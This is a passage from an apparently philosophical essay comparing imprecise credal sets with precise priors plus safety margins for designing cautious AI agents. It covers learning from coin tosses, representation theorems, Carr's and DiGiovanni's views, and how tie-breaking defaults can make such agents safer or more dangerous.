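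A smaller margin of 0.25s would let the agent bet on the urn while still declining the plain bet on H. But it would accept the bet on H with a sweetener of 0.3s, which the imprecise agent declines. To match the imprecise agent on sweetened bets both for and against H, the agent needs a prior of 0.5 and a margin of 0.4s, which is too large for it to bet on the urn. The loss-averse agent failed with the fair coin for the same reason.

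Critics might answer that refusing the urn bet isn't dangerous, and that seems right. The agent with the 0.4s margin declines every one of these bets that the imprecise agent declines, so it is at least as cautious. But if only caution mattered, an agent that never bet would be better still. Designers usually want an agent that holds back when its evidence is thin and acts when the evidence is good. If the default is to ask a person, the margin agent would also ask about routine risks with well-known odds, and people who get many needless questions may stop reading them carefully.

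The remaining option is to fit the margin to each event. Take an event whose probability interval has midpoint m and half-width w, and a bet on it that wins a dollars or loses b. The bet's lowest expected value is

(m − w)(a + b) − b = [m(a + b) − b] − w(a + b).

The part in square brackets is the expected value at the midpoint, and w(a + b) is the margin. For H, the half-width is 0.2, so a bet that wins or loses s has a margin of 0.4s. For the urn, the half-width and the margin are both 0. An agent that follows this formula accepts the same bets on single events as the imprecise agent with a declining default. But m and w are equivalent to the interval's endpoints, m − w and m + w, so the designers have still kept the interval.

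Even a complete list of intervals isn't enough once a bet involves several events. Suppose an agent owns a $100 ticket on heads at the coin's next toss and can exchange it for a $100 ticket on heads at the toss after that, plus $1. An imprecise agent accepts, because every function in its credal set gives the two tosses the same probability of heads, which makes the exchange worth exactly $1. An agent that subtracts a $20 margin for each ticket refuses. To avoid this mistake, it has to know that its uncertainty about one toss is also its uncertainty about the other. In general, it can set the margin equal to the difference between the bet's expected value under its prior and the bet's lowest expected value under any function in the credal set, but it needs the credal set to do this.

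### What happens when the agent learns

A fixed margin also goes wrong as evidence accumulates. As in the earlier example with the untested coin, each function in the credal set has a starting estimate that counts as much as ten tosses. The agent then sees 30 tosses, 19 of them heads. The function that began at 0.3 moves to (3 + 19)/40 = 0.55, and the one that began at 0.7 moves to (7 + 19)/40 = 0.65. The bet on heads at the next toss is now worth between 0.1s and 0.3s, so the imprecise agent accepts it under either default.

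The margin agent that began at 0.5 moves to (5 + 19)/40 = 0.6 and expects to gain 0.2s. It still refuses because its margin is 0.4s. If the coin does land heads 60 percent of the time, further tosses will only make the agent surer of that figure, and it will keep refusing a favorable bet.

Critics can let the margin shrink as the agent sees more tosses. After n tosses the half-width of the interval is 2/(10 + n), so the matching margin for a stake of s is 4s/(10 + n), which falls from 0.4s at the start to 0.1s after 30 tosses. A margin that shrinks with every observation works for this coin but not for the coin that Jack painted. Looking at that coin widened the agent's probability from exactly 0.5 to the whole interval, so the matching margin has to grow from 0 to 0.4s. Conditionalizing each function in the credal set gives the right answer in both cases, and it is hard to see what simpler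 rule would.

A credal set doesn't guarantee that the agent learns, though. Suppose each function assigns probability 1 to a particular chance of heads, 0.3 for one function and 0.7 for another. No number of tosses would change these functions, so the interval would stay the same. An agent that declined by default would never take an even-money bet on the coin. Designers have to choose functions that respond to evidence and decide how quickly they respond. If the starting estimates had counted as much as a hundred tosses, the same 30 tosses would have left an interval from about 0.38 to 0.68, and the agent would still be undecided.

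### Whether only behavior matters

Premise 3, that an agent's safety depends only on what it does, is hard to deny if "what it does" includes everything the agent would do and report in every possible situation. But nobody can observe all of that. Engineers have a limited record of the agent's past choices and whatever they know about how it works, and they need that knowledge to judge what it will do in situations outside the record. Petersen's example of menus with and without B+ illustrated a similar point about predicting choices from preferences.

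Suppose two agents have declined every bet on the coin so far. One has the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 and declines by default, while the other has a fixed rule against betting on coins. After 19 heads in 30 tosses, the first agent starts to bet. An engineer who had only the record of refusals would have no warning of this, but one who could inspect the interval would know in advance that the agent will start taking even-money bets once the lower end passes 0.5, and could decide whether that is too soon or too late.

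Keeping beliefs and tie-breaker separate also makes the agent easier to adjust. Designers can change the default from declining to asking without altering what the agent reports about H. If they instead made the agent cautious by lowering its probability for H from 0.5 to 0.45, it would decline the bet on H, but anyone who read its report of 45 percent would take it for evidence against H. The agent would also act on the lowered probability by betting against H.

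These advantages depend on the agent actually containing an interval and a default that engineers can find, not just choosing as if it did. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, make the same point about the theorems that derive a probability function and a utility function from an agent's preferences. They observe that one could represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it isn't one.

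Bets do not settle beliefs, which counts against both sides. A prior that fits all of an agent's bets need not be what the agent believes. And an agent that buys tickets on H below $30 and sells them above $70 may have no credal set, since a dealer who values the ticket at $50 and charges a $20 commission on each trade would quote the same prices.

### Are credences more than a summary of choices?

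Some philosophers would reject the distinction between what an agent believes and what fits its choices. If having a degree of belief is only a matter of being disposed to choose in certain ways, then a prior that fits all of an agent's choices is its belief, and the credal set adds nothing to the description.

Meacham and Weisberg argue against this view with a story about Sherlock Holmes. A blow to the head gives Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but doesn't change his preferences, understood as dispositions to act. Holmes is now confident that a certain plan will put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. A theorem that starts from his preferences would assign him the beliefs and desires he had before the blow. To the possible objection that no mind could be in such a state, Meacham and Weisberg reply that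 it adds an assumption about psychology that isn't part of the theorem.

Premise 3 implies that Holmes is as safe as ever, which is true as long as his dispositions stay the same. Still, few people would leave Adler alone with him. Beliefs and desires usually influence what people come to prefer, so his new ones are a reason to expect trouble later. If premise 3 covers all of Holmes's future behavior, the story doesn't refute it, but the story does show why a safety inspector would want to know about more than his present preferences.

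Everyday cases also separate belief from choice. Meacham and Weisberg mention people who know that cockroaches are harmless but would rather leave the room than brush one off their desk. An observer who inferred their beliefs from that choice alone would get them wrong. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek examined the main attempts to define degrees of belief by betting behavior or preferences and concluded that all of them fail. One of their counterexamples is a Zen monk who has beliefs but no preferences. Two such monks could differ over H, one with a probability of 0.5 and the other with the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, and no bet would reveal the difference because neither cares about winning. Eriksson and Hájek propose treating degree of belief as a basic concept that needs no such definition, though other philosophers still defend definitions based on preference. Even if the monks' beliefs do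 differ, the monks are equally harmless if they never act on them.

Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, raises a problem for inferring beliefs from choices. Unless we assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, preferences that fit a probability function also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. For example, we can replace each probability p with 1 + 9p, so that certainty becomes 10 and impossibility becomes 1. An agent with P(H) = 0.6 then has 6.4 for H and 4.6 for not-H, which add up to 11 instead of 10. If the agent values bets by subtracting 1 from each of these numbers before multiplying by the payoffs, a bet that wins $10 if H and loses $10 otherwise comes to 54 − 36 = 18, nine times its ordinary expected value of $2. The value of every other bet is also multiplied by nine, so the agent makes the same choices as before.

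These new numbers seem to describe the same beliefs on another scale, as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperature. If they do, the difference between precise and imprecise probabilities may also be only a difference of scale.

### Precise beliefs about chances

Carr develops this possibility in *Subjective Probability and the Content/Attitude Distinction*. On the theory she examines, assigning contents to mental states is a kind of measurement. The assignment has to preserve certain relations among the states, just as a temperature scale must give hotter objects higher numbers, but much of the rest is convention. A theorist can describe a bird's flight by its velocity, or by its speed and direction separately. Similarly, they can describe uncertainty about a coin with a set of probability functions, or with a single function that spreads its probability over the coin's possible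 chances of heads. If the theory is right, these two descriptions need not mark any psychological difference, and rationality can't require one instead of the other.

Carr uses a pair of coins much like the tested and untested ones, except that you know the first is fair and the second could have almost any bias. A person with precise credences can distinguish the coins by what they believe about each coin's chance of heads. They are certain that the fair coin's chance is 0.5, and they give a probability close to 0 to the other coin's chance being exactly 0.5. Carr adds that such a person could buy bets as if the lowest chance they consider possible were correct, and sell them as if the highest were. An agent evenly divided between a chance of 0.3 and a chance of 0.7 would then pay at most $30 for a $100 ticket on H and want at least $70 to sell one.

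This is a good reply to anyone who holds that only a set of probability functions can make an agent behave this way, but it helps the critic much less, because the agent no longer maximizes expected utility. Carr herself notes that separate buying and selling prices don't fit that rule if utilities are fixed. If designers gave the agent the same precise credences and had it maximize expected utility, it would pay $49 for the ticket.

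Oddly, the agent's single precise probability for H has no effect on its prices, which depend only on which chances the agent considers possible. If the agent came to think a chance of 0.3 ten times as likely as a chance of 0.7, its probability for H would drop from 0.5 to about 0.34, but its two prices would stay at $30 and $70.

The weights matter more if the agent ignores chances it considers very improbable, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does. It probably should ignore them, because otherwise a one-in-a-million suspicion that the coin has tails on both sides would reduce its buying price to zero. With such a cutoff, the agent can use ordinary conditionalization to determine which chances to drop as evidence comes in. This is an advantage of Carr's approach over a credal set whose functions may respond to evidence slowly or not at all.

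In a 2020 paper that Lennertz cites, Carr argues that precise credences are permissible even when the evidence is imprecise. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) defends beliefs that leave some questions of relative likelihood open. DiGiovanni takes a degree of belief to be the weight that someone gives a possibility because of its plausibility, and then uses in making decisions. This differs from the odds they would accept and from a probability function that someone else could use to make sense of their choices. A person who has to name one number for H may name 0.5, but it doesn't follow that they believed H to degree 0.5.

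DiGiovanni doubts that moving to beliefs about chances removes the problem. If the evidence doesn't determine a probability for H, it often won't determine how likely each possible chance is either. Giving every possibility equal weight doesn't solve this, because the result depends on how one describes the possibilities. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one meter. The probability that the next cube's side is under half a meter is one half if we spread probability evenly over the length of the side, one quarter if we spread it over the area of a face, and one eighth if we spread it over the volume.

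Carr can reply that a reasonable person may choose any of these, since she claims only that precise credences are permissible, not that the evidence singles one out. That seems enough to defend her thesis. But designers still have to make an arbitrary choice that can affect what the agent does, at least if the agent maximizes expected utility.

DiGiovanni also gives an example of what open-ended beliefs change in practice, which works like the small-improvement test but with evidence in place of money. Someone who doesn't know whether a pause in AI development would lower the risk of a catastrophe might treat the nearly 34,000 signatures on a letter calling for a pause as weak evidence that it would. If the number rises to 40,000, a person whose probability was exactly 0.5 should favor the pause, but a person whose interval ran from 0.45 to 0.65 can take account of the new signatures and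 still be undecided.

A person who is undecided about the consequences can turn to other reasons, such as moral duties that don't depend on consequences. DiGiovanni sees this as an advantage, and it bears on the complaint about tie-breakers. Suppose an agent considers expected value first and side effects second. With a precise probability of 0.5001 for H, it expects to gain a fifth of a cent from the $10 bet and takes it, whatever the side effects. With the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, expected value doesn't settle the choice, so the side effects do. The tie-breaker has this influence because the agent's probabilities are imprecise. Critics could include side effects in the utility function instead, which is often sensible, but they would then have to assign them an exact value.

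None of this shows that imprecise agents do better. DiGiovanni argues about what the evidence justifies, and explicitly avoids ranking beliefs by their results, since judging results in advance already requires beliefs about what will happen. Whether Carr or DiGiovanni is right, a designer needs the part of the agent that selects actions to distinguish a well-supported 0.5 from a guess and to have a rule that treats them differently.

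### What the critics get right

Imprecision makes an agent with a reckless tie-breaker more dangerous. Suppose an agent accepts whenever it is undecided, and is offered a million-dollar bet on H for a fee of $300,000. After the fee, the bet's expected value is between −$700,000 and +$100,000, so the agent is undecided and accepts. It accepts the mirror-image bet on the same terms. The two bets cancel out whether or not H is true, so the agent loses $600,000 in fees. A precise Bayesian with any prior would have refused at least one of the bets. Widening this agent's probability interval would increase the fees it is willing to pay.

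A default that sounds cautious can also do harm. Suppose an agent runs a plant in which a valve may be leaking, and its probability for a leak ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. Closing the valve costs $10 in lost production if there is no leak and nothing if there is one. Leaving it open costs $20 if there is a leak and nothing if there isn't. The expected cost of closing the valve is between $3 and $7, and the expected cost of leaving it open is between $6 and $14. The unanimity ranking doesn't settle the choice, because leaving the valve open is $1 cheaper at a probability of 0.3 but closing it is cheaper at 0.7. An agent whose default is to leave things as they are leaves the valve open. A precise Bayesian with a probability of 0.5 closes it, and so does an agent with the same interval that follows the best-worst-case rule. Asking a person would be a better default, but only if someone can answer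 in time and knows more about the valve than the agent does.

Critics are also nearly right about agents whose intervals are very wide. If the interval for H ran from 0 to 1, the agent would be undecided about every bet on H that could either win or lose, and its tie-breaker would settle them all. Intervals for long plans can widen quickly even when each step is fairly well understood. If a plan needs three independent steps to succeed, each with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, the plan's probability of success is between about 0.22 and 0.73.

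The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that this kind of uncertainty leaves open even the choice between a charity that distributes malaria nets and one that grants the wishes of sick children. The nets may affect population growth, and through it the distant future, in ways that nobody knows how to weigh, so both donations are maximal. DiGiovanni replies that the same rule gives sensible answers about modest goals, such as not getting hit by a car, and that the trouble comes from trying to count every consequence for all time. This suggests giving a cautious agent a narrow task whose consequences it can estimate. An agent that tried to weigh all the effects of its actions would almost always be undecided, so its safety would depend almost entirely on its default.
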